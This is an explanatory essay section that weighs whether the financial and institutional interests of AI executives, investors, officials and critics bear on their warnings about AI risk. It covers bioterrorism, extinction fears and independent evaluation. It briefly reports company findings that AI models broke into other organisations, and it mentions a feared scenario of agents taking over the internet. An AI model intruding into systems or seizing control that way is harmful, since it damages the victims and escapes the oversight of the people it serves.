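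Amodei's words on the day of the listing sound stricter than the policy. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over each system and not to bend to business pressure. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as treating a slowdown as a matter for the whole industry, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to help build later models. Shareholders may also object to a long delay. Amodei's promise will be much more credible if Anthropic ever holds back a model while a competitor is ahead.

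### Schmidt's investments and defence work

Schmidt has interests in both AI and defence. He chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020, and for part of that time he also led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he had invested directly in several AI start-ups while leading the commission, and that funds he had backed had made dozens more such investments. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule. He also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021.

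He now also makes weapons through Swift Beat, a drone company he leads. In July 2025, five months after his BBC interview, the Ukrainian government announced that Swift Beat would supply it with hundreds of thousands of drones. Fear of hostile states benefits the company, though drones are no use against the biological attack he described.

His proposals fit his financial interests fairly closely. An investor in AI companies benefits when governments monitor those companies without regulating them heavily, and when export controls on chips hold back their Chinese competitors. But his beliefs may have led to some of the investments, since he was warning about China's progress in AI years before he supplied drones to Ukraine. People often invest in what they already think is important, and the investment then gives them a reason not to change their minds.

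Gates has a less direct interest. Microsoft, which he co-founded, owns a large stake in OpenAI and rents out computing power. His proposal to let open models run only on platforms that governments can check would probably send business to large cloud companies like Microsoft. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether smaller hosts could meet the same standard, but Microsoft's potential gain is no reason to think he is wrong about pathogens.

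### Warnings from people without shares

McCallum has no reported stake in an AI company, and he gives biological misuse more weight than any other kind. His agency, MI5, does have an interest, since a new threat can justify a new centre and a larger budget. The public would also blame it more for missing a danger than for exaggerating one.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists many others who warn about AI but have no such stake. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI.

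Alexander also notes that several executives gave their warnings before they had AI products to sell. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. This is strong evidence that they did not invent the danger to promote a product, but weaker evidence that self-interest plays no part in the remedies they favour now. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Someone who holds that view and then starts an AI company has a strong incentive to count himself among the good guys, whom such regulation would help.

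Alexander's examples mostly concern extinction through loss of control. The biology and biosecurity experts who gave the Forecasting Research Institute their estimates provide better support on bioterrorism, though some of them work in a field that receives more money when people fear epidemics. Safety researchers outside the companies are not always independent either. Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy has paid for much AI safety research, was another early investor in Anthropic.

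People who dismiss the warnings also have interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and strict rules could reduce the value of AI start-ups. Jensen Huang was running Nvidia when he told Trump in September that there had been too much alarmism, and Nvidia sells fewer chips if its customers slow down. Yann LeCun, the best-known scientist to reject the fear of extinction, runs an AI company worth about $3 billion. KSL describes founders and investors at a San Francisco event in October 2026 who praised the government's hands-off approach and expected it to raise their profits. Researchers on bias compete with safety researchers for grants and attention, and critics of AI sell books and newsletters. Rejecting arguments because the speaker has an interest would exclude nearly everyone in this debate.

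### Sincere but mistaken

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that warnings of extinction may be "sincere but simply wrong" and may do AI safety more harm than good. They complain that the argument over motives overlooks this possibility, since people treat those who raise the alarm as geniuses and ask only whether they are kind or evil. They also doubt that anyone coordinated the support for Jacob Coxon after he resigned. They think safety researchers had been frustrated that the summer's cyberattacks attracted so little notice, and were eager to speak once reporters were listening.

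Honest people can easily come to share a mistaken belief, especially at companies that attract employees who already expect superintelligence and may lose those who doubt it. Coxon's loss of his shares shows that he believed what he wrote, but people have given up far more for false beliefs.

Narayanan and Kapoor take some warnings seriously. They think governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and that Amodei's fear of agents taking over the internet, though exaggerated in its wording, at least deserves study. They regard AI as an amplifier of existing dangers and object to treating AI-assisted bioterrorism as a problem to solve mainly by changing the models. On that view, improving protection against disease would matter more than improving how chatbots behave.

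### Where motives matter

A company's interests matter most when outsiders can't check its claims, which is usually the case for its internal tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's reports that its own models broke into other organisations deserve more trust, because they damage the company and the victims can check them.

The speakers' interests are also a good reason to read a proposed law closely. A legislator can ask whether small developers are exempt, who chooses the auditor, and whether the developer remains liable when a user commits the crime. These questions are useful even if every executive is sincere, since an honest person can still propose a rule that happens to favour his own company.

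We cannot learn from the speakers' interests whether a novice with a chatbot can make a virus, or how many people would try. A laboratory trial would have the same result if Amodei owned no shares and Schmidt had never sold drones. But AI companies do control some of the evidence, including records of what users ask and how models behave before release. Outside evaluators could make that evidence more trustworthy, but only if the companies cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome finding or stop them from publishing it.
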